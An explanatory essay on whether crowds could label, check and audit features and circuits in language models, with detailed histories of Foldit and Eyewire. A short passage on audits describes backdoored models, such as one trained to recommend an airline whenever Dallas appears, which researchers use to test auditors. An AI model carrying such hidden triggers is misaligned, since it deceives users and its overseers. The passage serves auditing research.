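# Could crowds of people help to interpret and audit AI models, as they helped with protein folding and brain mapping?

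## What would a crowd be asked to do inside an AI model?

Crowd science is research in which many people, recruited by open call, each do a small share of the work. Its best-known projects include Foldit, a game whose players fold proteins, and Eyewire, a game whose players trace nerve cells through microscope images of a retina. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. This young field has a lot of sorting and labelling to do, and several groups have tried to give some of it to a crowd.

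A crowd would have work to do because developers design a neural network's training process, not its inner workings. Training sets the numbers inside the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not. The finished model works, but its many small parts have no labels.

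### From a neuron to a circuit

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model continues with "Austin". It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs each token through a stack of layers containing small units of calculation called neurons. At each token, a neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, its activation. Suppose one neuron's activation stays near zero through "The capital of the state containing" and then jumps at "Dallas". The neuron might respond to Dallas, but it might equally respond to Texas, large cities, American football teams or words that begin with D. The only way to find out is to look at its activation on a lot of other text.

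Other text often contradicts the explanation. The same neuron may be just as active on custard recipes, in which case researchers call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes another in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. This neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The shared name is clear from the neuron's effect on the output, but someone who reads only the inputs sees two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of those inputs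 does not mention John.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network can represent more things than it has neurons by representing each thing as a pattern across many neurons, which works as long as few of those things come up at once. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

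A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the first one's activity. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard recipe. Start with the model's activity at one token, a list of numbers h. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, with no negative entries, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from z, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, so all activity in the long list costs something, and λ sets the price. The cheap solution is to leave nearly every entry at zero on any given token and let a few do the work. Each entry is a feature, a pattern across many neurons that, with luck, stands for one thing. At "Dallas" one would hope to find a handful of active features, say one for places in Texas and one for big cities, in place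 of thousands of neurons at middling values.

The reconstruction is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a version rebuilt from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even flawless labels for the features would describe only an approximation of the model.

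In late 2026 researchers reopened the question of which unit to use. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026) on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to predict almost as well as before. The count was about 14,000 for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and about 286,000 for the largest. Both sides can be right, because neurons may be cleaner than people thought even if too many are involved in a single word for anyone to read through them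 all. The dispute changes less for a crowd project than one might expect, since each contributor gets one unit and a page of evidence about it either way.

Neurons and features work in sequence, and a circuit is a set of them that together carries out one step of the model's computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model answers questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that handle separate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output. In the Dallas sentence, one set would map Dallas to Texas and a later one would map Texas to Austin.

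### Five jobs, and what would count as a right answer

People usually imagine a crowd writing explanations of a model's features. Each contributor would see a feature's top-activating examples, the passages on which it is most active, and write a short description of what they have in common, such as "cities in Texas" for passages that mention Houston, Dallas and El Paso. The results can be loose. On Neuronpedia, a public database of model features, one feature has the label "large numbers" and a longer label that describes it as firing on mentions of quantity such as "million", "rows" and "500". The two labels do not quite match, since 500 is not very large and "rows" is not a number.

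A correct explanation would cover everything that activates the feature and nothing else. Top-activating examples can't show whether an explanation does this, because they leave out weaker activity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Someone who read twenty passages about Colorado could easily miss the tornadoes. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron whose seemingly unrelated activity often comes just before the word "boat"; the labelling tool had looked only at the text before the activity. The choice of texts matters too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions inside BERT, an early Google language model, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They add that people can find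 plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. A contributor's confidence in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, and so is agreement among ten contributors who saw the same examples.

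Checking somebody else's explanation is easier. A contributor would see the label "cities in Texas" and some new passages, then predict which passages will activate the feature. Running the model would show which predictions were correct. Many labels fail when tested. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rule for 79 per cent of a random sample of autoencoder units, but only 26 per cent passed a test on held-out tokens. Passing required a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects.

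Once there is an answer key, the hard part is choosing the passages. Tigges and colleagues gave their neuron descriptions to a judge model, which could then distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is an easy test. The label "cities in Texas" will do well on it even if the feature covers every American city, and the mistake will show only if somebody tries a city outside Texas, such as Chicago. A wrong prediction may also come from a careless contributor rather than a bad label, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that evaluations of this kind are often noisy and expensive.

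A crowd could also be asked whether the model should be using a feature at all. Suppose a company has a model sort job applications, and a feature for places in Texas affects the ranking. People would have to judge whether that is relevant to the job. They might also have to judge whether a feature for violent threats is harmful, or whether the model needs it to recognise threats and refuse to help. Part of this is measurable. One can switch a feature off to see whether the decisions change, and check how well it picks out harmful cases. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

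But whether a Texas address should count against an applicant depends on the task, sometimes on the law, and often on whose values apply, rather than on facts about the network. A consensus, one answer computed from several people's answers, may be as close to correct as anyone can get. It may also be a shared prejudice, and people can't tell which by examining the model.

Grouping features and tracing circuits is harder, mostly because there are so many features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which gave 425,984 features. On a single example, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of them changed when the researchers altered the input. To draw a readable circuit, someone has to discard most of these and merge the rest, for instance by putting several Texas-related features into one group. Neuronpedia's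 users can do this on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a given prompt. The merged groups are called "supernodes", and Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter highlighted a method by Giuseppe Birardi that automates the merging, tested on circuits for US state capitals.

A good way to test a finished circuit is to predict what an intervention will do, then try it. If the group labeled "Texas" does represent Texas, replacing its activity with the activity for California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Sharkey and colleagues describe the same procedure with countries, copying activity from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" to see which parts change the answer from Paris to Rome. The procedure finds only the parts that carry the difference between the two prompts, so it misses those that carry shared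 information, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

There may be no single correct grouping. Where a small autoencoder has one feature for cats, a larger one may have separate features for Siamese, Persians and Maine Coons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* treats the number of features as a "knob" for adjusting the level of detail. Two contributors who group at different levels of detail could both be right, which makes it hard to score them by agreement.

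An audit is a structured search for hidden faults, unwanted aims or unsafe behaviour in a model. The contributor gets the model, some tools for looking inside it and the suspicion that something may be wrong, rather than a particular feature to label. For example, someone might have trained the model to recommend a particular airline whenever a text mentions Dallas. An auditor who discovers this can easily confirm it by comparing what the model recommends when a text mentions Dallas and when it mentions Denver. If an auditor finds no fault, that result is harder to confirm, because the model may be sound or the auditor may never have tried a text that mentions Dallas.

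Researchers practise on models whose faults they already know, so that they can score the results. Shone and Dunlap used models that had been trained to misbehave, including some with backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger), and found that looking at neurons helped an auditor uncover the misbehaviour. With a new model, nobody knows how many faults there are or whether they resemble the ones researchers plant.

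### Three kinds of crowd

A "crowd" can mean volunteer players, paid online workers or a small trained community, and these groups have little in common. Volunteers join because they enjoy the task or care about the cause. They choose their own hours and leave when they get bored, so a project has to hold their interest. Paid workers take tasks in batches through a marketplace website. A project can recruit them as quickly as its funding allows, and they will do dull work, but they get only a few minutes of instruction and earn more by hurrying. Small trained communities also begin with an open call, but their members, who may number only a few dozen, stay for weeks or months, learn the tools and get to know one another.

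Paid workers seem well suited to checking a label against ten passages. They are probably not suited to tracing a circuit through twenty thousand candidate features, and hardly anyone would entrust an audit to strangers who spend five minutes each on it. One kind of crowd's failure at one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence about how a different kind would do at another.

### How many parts there are

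Neuronpedia gives the best idea of the volume of work. Johnny Lin started it in 2023, and an early experimental game collected just over 10,000 explanations from players. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the database held more than 60 million features and 50 million explanations, from 11 models. People can have written only a small fraction of those explanations.

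*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) later announced a larger single release, of more than 64 million features from ten Gemma 3 models, produced by Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 project. Together with the features Neuronpedia held in March 2025, that makes over 120 million, if none were deleted in between. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed about forty models and still advertised a search over 50 million features. That cannot be a full count, because Gemma Scope 2 alone contributed more. That month Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million "community explanations", a figure that does not separate explanations people typed from those a model generated.

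At one minute per feature, a single pass through the 60 million features of March 2025 would take a million hours, or 500 people working full time for a year, with nobody checking their answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls it infeasible to interpret each feature by hand, which is plainly right for complete coverage. A crowd could still work on a selection, such as the few hundred features that matter to one behaviour, or those whose automated labels fail their tests.

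A protein's folded shape and a retina's wiring exist whether or not any player finds them. Do a language model's features also have meanings that are already there, which many people with little training could find and someone else could then confirm?

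## How did Foldit make protein folding a job for amateurs?

A protein begins as a chain of amino acids, which folds into one compact shape called its native structure. The order of the amino acids determines the shape. Biologists can read that order from DNA, but the shape is much harder to observe. Biochemists want to know the shape because it explains much of what the protein does. The folding problem is to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids.

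Even a small protein has around a thousand degrees of freedom, or independent ways to bend and turn, so it has far too many possible shapes to try them all. But the native structure almost always has the lowest energy of any shape the chain could take, and a computer can estimate the energy of any given shape. Rosetta, a suite of programs from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, does this by adding up the effects of good and bad contacts. For example, hydrogen bonds lower the energy, and atoms that sit too close together raise it. Foldit's score is Rosetta's energy with the sign reversed, so a player who knows no chemistry can see at once whether a move helped, even though nobody yet knows the native structure.

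Unlike a test of a feature's label, this score does not depend on anyone's choice of examples. But it is only an estimate, and players later found several ways to score highly with the wrong shape.

Rosetta could already search for low-energy shapes on its own. It makes random changes to the chain and tends to keep those that lower the energy. But moving one strand past another makes atoms collide on the way, so the energy rises sharply before it falls. A program that tends to reject such rises will get stuck in one shape even when a similar shape has much lower energy. Baker's group hoped that people could spot these better shapes.

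### Rosetta with a mouse

David Baker's laboratory had run out of room for computers, so it asked volunteers to lend theirs through a project named Rosetta@home, whose screen saver displayed the protein as the program folded it. In a 2020 interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalled letters from volunteers who thought that the computer was folding badly and that they could do better. Baker discussed this on a hike with a computer scientist he knew through his daughter, and they came up with Foldit. The game opened to the public in May 2008. Cooper, Treuille and colleagues reported in *The challenge of designing scientific discovery games* (2010) that after two years it had attracted more than 57,000 players and offered roughly 600 prediction puzzles.

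A puzzle was usually a partly folded protein, open for about a week. Players could drag any part of it with the mouse while Rosetta's routines adjusted the rest. The "shake" button searched for better positions for the sidechains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the chain. "Wiggle" moved everything a little at a time in whatever direction lowered the energy. "Rebuild" tried new shapes for a stretch of chain, and "tweak" rotated a helix or shifted a strand along its neighbour. Players could freeze a section, or stretch a rubber band between two amino acids to pull them together while another tool ran. A slider weakened the repulsion between atoms, so that a player could make a big rearrangement first and fix the collisions afterwards.

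The display marked the places that needed work, with spiky red balls for clashes between atoms, red bubbles for empty spaces, and yellow spheres for hydrophobic (water-avoiding) sidechains that were on the outside and probably belonged in the interior. Blue bars marked hydrogen bonds, and the chain was colored from red, where it scored badly, to green, where it scored well. The designers hid the hydrogen atoms and displayed only the worst clash for each amino acid, because the clash markers would otherwise have covered a badly squashed protein.

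The team also gave up some accuracy to make the tools fast enough to play with. They let the chain distort in small ways that Rosetta normally rules out, and deducted points for it. Players distorted the chain more than the biochemists could accept until the team raised the penalty.

### Training and competition

New players learned from introductory levels that ran from "One Small Clash" to "Rubber Band Reversal". Each level introduced a new idea and set a target score that was easiest to reach by using it. Short text hints appeared in response to the player's actions. Before releasing the levels, the designers watched three to five people at a time play them and think aloud, fixed whatever confused the players, and tested the levels again with new people.

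After release, the designers could see where players gave up. In one revision they changed all the hints, removed a level named "Close the Gap" and added a different one. Completion rates rose overall, but a large drop-off appeared where the old level had been. Sixteen days later they put the level back and the drop-off disappeared, so its absence had been causing a noticeable share of new players to quit.

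Beginners could then practise on proteins of known structure. The team distorted each protein's fold and displayed the correct structure as a transparent guide. Only players with fewer than 150 points could play these practice puzzles. Players could try the real puzzles without finishing the introductory levels.

An unsolved protein had no target score, so players competed against one another and earned points by their rank in each puzzle. Groups could share half-finished structures. People who worked alone objected that a group member could take a colleague's solution and jump to the top, so the Foldit team split the ranking into "soloists" and "evolvers", who improved other people's work. Within groups, some players specialised in starting structures and others in refining them at the end. In a survey, many players said they played to contribute to science, while others liked the competition,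 the company of other players or the shapes. Few of the top players worked in biochemistry.

The team also had to fix the game's scoring. In 2008 it was preparing for CASP8, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. On practice puzzles from the previous contest, players often raised their scores but ended up further from the true structure than they had started. The biochemists used what they knew about related proteins to add penalties for implausible changes, and players then began to improve on the starting models. Experts picked the contest entries from player solutions that often numbered in the thousands, and the results were uneven. Cooper and colleagues report that one entry came first of 77 for its target and another came 69th of 85.

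### Ten blind puzzles

In 2010 the developers published a more direct comparison. They had posted ten puzzles whose answers were not publicly available, and had given Rosetta's own "rebuild and refine" procedure the same starting models. Once the true structures were known, they measured how far each side's best-scoring model was from the truth. The measure is

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

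where each d is the distance between a carbon atom in the model's chain and the same atom in the native structure, with the two laid over each other as closely as possible. The unit is the ångström, a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Neighbouring atoms in a protein sit one or two ångströms apart.

| Puzzle | Amino acids | Players (Å) | Rosetta (Å) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986875 | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 | Players closer |
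| 986698 | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 | Players closer |
| 986836 | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 | Players closer |
| 987088 | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 | Players closer |
| 987162 | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 | Players closer |
| 987076 | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 | Similar |
| 986629 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Similar |
| 987145 | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 | Similar |
| 986844 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 | Rosetta closer, but still wrong |
| 986961 | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 | Rosetta closer, but still wrong |

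Players won five puzzles, roughly tied Rosetta on three and lost two. The developers dismissed Rosetta's two winning models as basically incorrect. That is fair, but by the same standard the players' win on puzzle 986836 is less impressive, because their model was also 5.7 ångströms out. The first two results are the impressive ones. In the second, players picked the most accurate of ten starting models and improved it.

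The first puzzle best shows what people added. The starting model was 4.28 ångströms from the native structure because a strand at the end of the chain had changed places with its neighbour. To swap them back, a player had to pull the strand out, unravel much of the protein and thread the strand in again. The score fell a long way and recovered only once the strand was in place and its contacts had formed. The top scorer's record covers two hours of play, including a stretch in which almost every move would have looked like a mistake judged by score alone. Only 8 per cent of players made the swap correctly.

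Rosetta tried some partly swapped shapes but dropped them because their energy was high. Its final model was slightly worse than the one it started with.

Players did much worse when they started with only a straight, unfolded chain. The tools could reach the native structure from there, but players had trouble finding the right moves. The developers concluded that players were better at repairing a partly correct model, where the display could show particular faults, than at folding a chain from the start.

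### A monkey virus and a million models

Foldit's most famous result came the next year. Crystallographers had been trying to determine the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from the Mason–Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in macaques. Scientific American's *Foldit Gamers Solve Riddle of HIV Enzyme within 3 Weeks* described the problem as a decade old. The headline is slightly inaccurate, since the enzyme is only related to HIV's.

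Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and record how the rays scatter, but the recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein. One remedy, molecular replacement, uses a rough model of the protein as a first guess. If the guess is close enough, the calculation produces a map that crystallographers can refine. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) report in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* that they tried every available program and the known structures of related enzymes, and none worked. Neither did an existing model of the same protein from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), another way of measuring structure.

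In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game*, Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011) gave the problem to Foldit's players, who started from the NMR model. According to a conference abstract on Science24, the puzzle ran for three weeks and a team named the Contenders produced the successful model. Players produced over a million models.

Much of the difficulty lay in a flap, a loop that folds over the enzyme's active site. The flap has an unusual shape in the monkey virus's enzyme, so the related structures were a poor guide to it. Gilski and colleagues found that in the protein's core, the players' model was about as accurate as those structures, but it had the flap generally right, which was enough to start the refinement.

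The players' model was therefore a first guess, which crystallographers refined into a finished structure. They could check it against X-ray data that were independent of Foldit's score, so one good model among a million candidates was enough, and the failures used little besides computer time.

### Recipes

Baker's group also wanted to know what good players were doing. In June 2009, it gave players a way to write down their routines as "recipes" and share them, rather than training a program on the game's logs. The first editor only let players string together actions from a menu. In October, the team added a scripting language with loops and conditions.

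*Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) reports that 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes 158,682 times over three and a half months in 2010. Some recipes rebuilt whole regions and could run overnight. Others refined the chain one segment at a time, or just set up rubber bands for the next step.

Two recipes became especially popular. Quake, by a player named Grom, squeezed the protein with rubber bands, released it, ran shake and wiggle, and repeated this with other bands. Blue Fuse, by a player named vertex, got a similar effect by reducing the repulsion between atoms to a few per cent of its normal strength, which let the atoms overlap and the protein pack tightly. When the recipe restored full repulsion, the atoms pushed one another apart, and the chain sometimes settled into a better arrangement than before. Vertex had adapted Blue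 Fuse from another player's recipe, Acid Tweeker, and many players adapted it in turn. "To 'Fuze' has even become a Foldit verb," vertex wrote in an email quoted in the University of Washington's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers' strategies* (2011).

Over the same period, scientists in Baker's laboratory had independently developed nearly the same method as the players, in an algorithm called Fast Relax that they had not yet published. It too lowered the repulsion, to 2 per cent, and restored it to full strength in repeated rounds, keeping the lowest-energy shape it found.

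Khatib and colleagues compared the methods on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse was more efficient than Classic Relax, the method Rosetta had used since 2002, and Fast Relax was better than both. Blue Fuse was at a disadvantage in that comparison because Foldit's tools are simplified versions of Rosetta's. When the researchers rewrote Fast Relax using only the tools in the game, Blue Fuse reached lower energies in runs shorter than 200 seconds, while Fast Relax did better in longer runs. Players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average.

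No recipe in the study produced a top model without human intervention. A recipe that polishes the chain segment by segment is useless on an unfolded chain, because players would have to redo all the polishing once the chain had folded, so expert players saved such recipes for the end. In 2011, players had automated many of the steps, but they still had to decide which one to run and when.

### When a high score was wrong

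Foldit's developers learned repeatedly that players pursue whatever the score rewards. For example, they added electron density maps, the three-dimensional clouds that crystallographers calculate from X-ray data and build their models into. At first the game only displayed the map, and players ignored it because their usual strategies scored better without it. Once the developers made fit to the map part of the score, players built accurate models.

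*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) then reported a contest on a yeast protein of unknown structure. In it, 469 Foldit players competed with two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. The crystallographers and students each worked alone. The best Foldit model came from a group in which one player made most of the moves and others refined the details.

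The players were at a disadvantage in the raw results because Foldit required a model of the whole chain, while the other competitors could leave out parts of the protein that were too disordered to appear clearly in the map. The researchers therefore trimmed the Foldit models to the parts that the top crystallographer had modelled. The best Foldit model was then the best in the contest, with the fewest clashes and a marginally better R-free, which measures how badly a model disagrees with X-ray data held back from the fitting.

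The players had some help. An expert decided which parts to keep, although the game had not let players use their own judgement. Foldit's score also accounted for more physics than Coot, the program the crystallographers and students used, and Horowitz and colleagues think this probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the two automatic programs did worse than the players, including one built on Rosetta.

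Protein design exposed deeper faults in the score. It reverses the usual task, so players invent a shape and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and seven days to turn it into a design. The first top-scoring designs were long, stretched-out helices with no interior. Their energy was very low, but a design's intended shape must also have a lower energy than every other shape the same sequence could take, and the score did not measure this.

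The team added three rules, one of which required a certain share of the amino acids to be buried inside the protein. Players then designed compact bundles of helices. The researchers had bacteria make 12 of them, and six folded as single, stable molecules.

Players had worked out that helices scored better than sheets, and competitive players built nothing else, so the team capped helices at half the protein. The new designs, which mixed helices and sheets, looked as good as an expert's, but only 4 of the 37 that the researchers tested folded properly. Many had parts of the chain bent into strained positions, and Rosetta's energy function underestimated the energy of this strain. Specialists had not noticed the error because, unlike players, they usually assembled their designs from pieces of natural proteins, which are rarely strained in this way. The team corrected the energy function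 in both Rosetta and the game, and gave players better tools for building unstrained chains. Of the next 97 mixed designs, 46 folded properly.

Fifty-six of 146 designs worked. They came from 36 players, the most prolific of whom made ten, and covered 20 kinds of fold, including one that nobody had seen in nature. The researchers determined detailed structures for four designs, and these matched the players' models to within 1.7 ångströms. Players had flagged five of the successful designs as personal favourites, though these had not been top scorers.

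The game's records also show that players searched differently from automated programs. The five players who made Foldit1, a successful design, went back to an earlier version and tried another path at 17 points, compared with two in a typical automated run.

Koepnick and colleagues thought the most important lesson was that players can improve a scientific model by finding where it fails. This works only if somebody makes the proteins and tests them. The strained designs had excellent scores and looked right to experts, so it took laboratory results to show whether they worked.

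### After AlphaFold

In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in that year's CASP contest about as accurately as experiments could determine them. Foldit's original job, getting from a sequence to a natural shape, lost most of its purpose, because no crowd was going to compete with a program that did this reliably.

Foldit had already begun to move from predicting protein structures to designing proteins. Baker said in *Protein designer David Baker* that "now it is for protein design", with several hundred people playing at any one time. Players have since taken up drug design as well. *Drugit* (2025) describes a version of the game in which they propose small molecules that might stick to a given protein. Over ten rounds they suggested several thousand, and experts and computer calculations narrowed these down to a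 few for chemists to make. One bound to its target, and a crystal structure confirmed that it bound as the player had intended. The researchers present this result as a proof of concept.

Another job is to repair old structures. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures from experiments, does not require peer review of the models scientists deposit, and many contain mistakes. AlphaFold was trained on this archive, and Petrides, Joosten and colleagues point out in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) that such methods still rely on its accuracy. An automated project, PDB-REDO, has reworked more than 180,000 entries, but it makes only low-risk changes, so the worst entries often stay poor.

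The researchers picked 58 poor entries, most of them by hand, and turned each into a week-long puzzle. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle on average. Software grouped similar solutions, refined the 100 best-scoring distinct ones and chose the one that best fit the X-ray data. For each protein, the researchers then ran PDB-REDO on both the published model and the winning solution and compared the results.

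Starting from the players' model gave better overall geometry in 43 of the 58 cases and worse in 13. Clashes between atoms improved most. Fit to the data showed no clear trend, with R-free improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. The gain in geometry is real but expected, because the researchers had looked for entries with bad geometry and Foldit's score rewards good geometry.

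Some of the repairs may matter to biologists. In the new model of one yeast protein, an amino acid is 3.2 ångströms from its previous position. That amino acid is the same in all 1,522 related sequences the researchers checked, which suggests the protein needs it.

When PDB-REDO reworks an entry, it now checks for a Foldit model and uses it unless the published model fits the data clearly better. This rule selected the players' model in 42 of the 58 test cases. With the rule, the number of entries whose fit got worse fell from 29 to 21, but the number with better geometry also fell, from 43 to 33.

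The study did not test Foldit's tools without players, so it cannot separate the players' skill from the benefit of Rosetta's energy function. One player, Galaxie, produced the winning model in ten of the 58 puzzles, which suggests that skill mattered. Most of the winners the researchers asked had combined adjustments by hand with scripts. But some winning solutions came from scripts and automated tools alone, which no recipe had achieved in the 2011 study.

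## How did volunteers help to map the brain in Eyewire and FlyWire?

Foldit could rate a player's protein without a known correct answer because Rosetta could estimate the protein's energy. Eyewire had no such formula, and its players traced nerve cells that nobody had traced before, so the game judged each player's work by comparing it with other players' work. A project in which a crowd labels a model's features would probably have to do something similar.

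Sebastian Seung's laboratory, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and now at Princeton, released a test version of Eyewire in February 2012 and the full game that December. In 2019 the same group started FlyWire, in which some of the best Eyewire players did more difficult work on the brain of a fruit fly.

### From slices to a wiring diagram

Neurons pass signals to one another mostly at contacts called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into thousands of slices, each about 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and software aligns the photographs in a stack. In a single photograph, the branch of a neuron looks like a blob. The next photograph has a similar blob in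 nearly the same place, so a person can trace the branch by following the blob through the stack.

A neural network now does most of the work of following neurons through the stack of images. It learns to detect the boundaries between cells from small volumes that people have traced by hand. Software then divides the stack into segments, each of which should belong to a single neuron. The mistakes are either splits, which leave one neuron in several pieces, or mergers, which join parts of two neurons. People correct both by proofreading the segments. Other software finds the synapses, and the researchers can then list which neurons connect to which.

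Eyewire used images of a patch of mouse retina about 0.3 by 0.35 millimetres. Its software cut the cells into far more pieces than necessary, so players mostly joined pieces together. They could not split a piece that contained parts of two cells.

### One cube, step by step

The game divided the retina into overlapping cubes, each 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on a side. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) describes the player's task in each cube. The screen showed a slice through the cube next to a three-dimensional picture. A few segments, called the "seed", were already coloured. They belonged to a neuron that earlier players had traced up to the cube's wall, and the player had to colour the rest of that neuron inside the cube without colouring anything else.

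The player moved through the slices, looking for places where the coloured branch continued into an uncoloured segment. Clicking a segment turned it blue and added it to the three-dimensional picture. When nothing seemed to be missing, the player pressed "Submit", received a score and went on to another cube. The task was difficult because the images were noisy, branches forked without warning and players' attention lapsed.

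Players scored higher if others had coloured the same segments. Kim and colleagues admit that this rewards agreement, but say that agreement tends to go with accuracy. Newcomers started on tutorial cubes that an expert had already coloured, so the game could show them after each click whether they were right.

The game then combined the players' traces by a vote on each segment. According to Eyewire's *The Consensus*, every segment has a confidence value, which is the likelihood that it belongs to the neuron and depends on how many players included it. A vote from a player with more than 80 per cent accuracy on previous cubes has a weight of 1, and any other vote has a weight of 0.1.

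Suppose three accurate players and two inaccurate ones trace the same cube. The total weight is 3.2. If the confidence value were simply the weighted share of the vote (Eyewire's actual rule differs between its two levels of cube), three segments might come out like this:

| Segment | Coloured by | Share of players | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five players | 100% | 100% |
| B | Two accurate players | 40% | 63% |
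| C | Both inaccurate players | 40% | 6% |

A simple headcount could not separate B from C. The weights keep B and drop C.

Once a cube had a weight of 3, or 2 for a Level 2 cube, a program called the spawner checked whether the agreed branch reached a wall of the cube. If it did, the spawner created a new cube on the other side, with the end of the branch as its seed. Players traced a neuron through thousands of cubes this way, without anyone planning the route. But if players wrongly agreed that a piece of a neighbouring cell belonged to the neuron, the spawner could create new cubes from that piece too, and other players would then trace the wrong cell.

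When Eyewire opened, between 10 and 18 people traced each cube. Kim and colleagues give a typical figure of 5 to 10 in 2014, and the number later fell to five at most. It fell because Eyewire began estimating players' accuracy as they played and assigning cubes accordingly, so it no longer needed many people to outvote the careless ones. The game stops offering a cube to accurate players once the people who have traced it reach a combined weight of 4, which takes four accurate players or forty inaccurate ones.

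### Scouts, Scythes and the Grim Reaper

Some mistakes remained after the vote, so Eyewire promoted its better players to look for them. Eyewire's *Scouts & Scythes Manual 2.0* describes two ranks for these players. A Scout can open any cube in a cell and inspect the consensus. If the consensus is missing a branch or includes part of another cell, the Scout flags the cube, explains the problem in a shared log and attaches a screenshot. A Scythe can also change the consensus. Players can ask for a promotion or apply during the major competitions.

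A Scythe's correction has a weight of 3, but the weight hardly matters because the correction replaces the consensus entirely. If another Scythe disagrees, the latest correction stands. Staff members who play as the "Grim Reaper" rank above the Scythes and have a weight of one million. Once a staff member has corrected a cube, no Scythe can change it. So the crowd's votes produced the first draft of each neuron, and a hierarchy of experts, many of them former beginners, made the final decisions.

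Because these experts could see the whole cell, they could find mistakes that the voters had missed. A piece of the wrong neuron may look reasonable inside one cube, but after it has grown through twenty more, it is a long branch heading somewhere that kind of neuron doesn't go. Players often spotted these branches in the overview and reported them by chat or email.

### When players made the same mistake

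Kim and colleagues used two measures of accuracy:

precision = correctly coloured volume / all the volume the player coloured

recall = correctly coloured volume / all the volume that belongs to the neuron

Players lose precision when they colour too much and recall when they stop too early. On one test neuron, the consensus was much more accurate than any of the 5,881 individual players. Practice also helped. Among 208 players who had each submitted at least 500 cubes, precision and recall both improved over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours of play. Earlier crowd projects that sorted images needed far less training.

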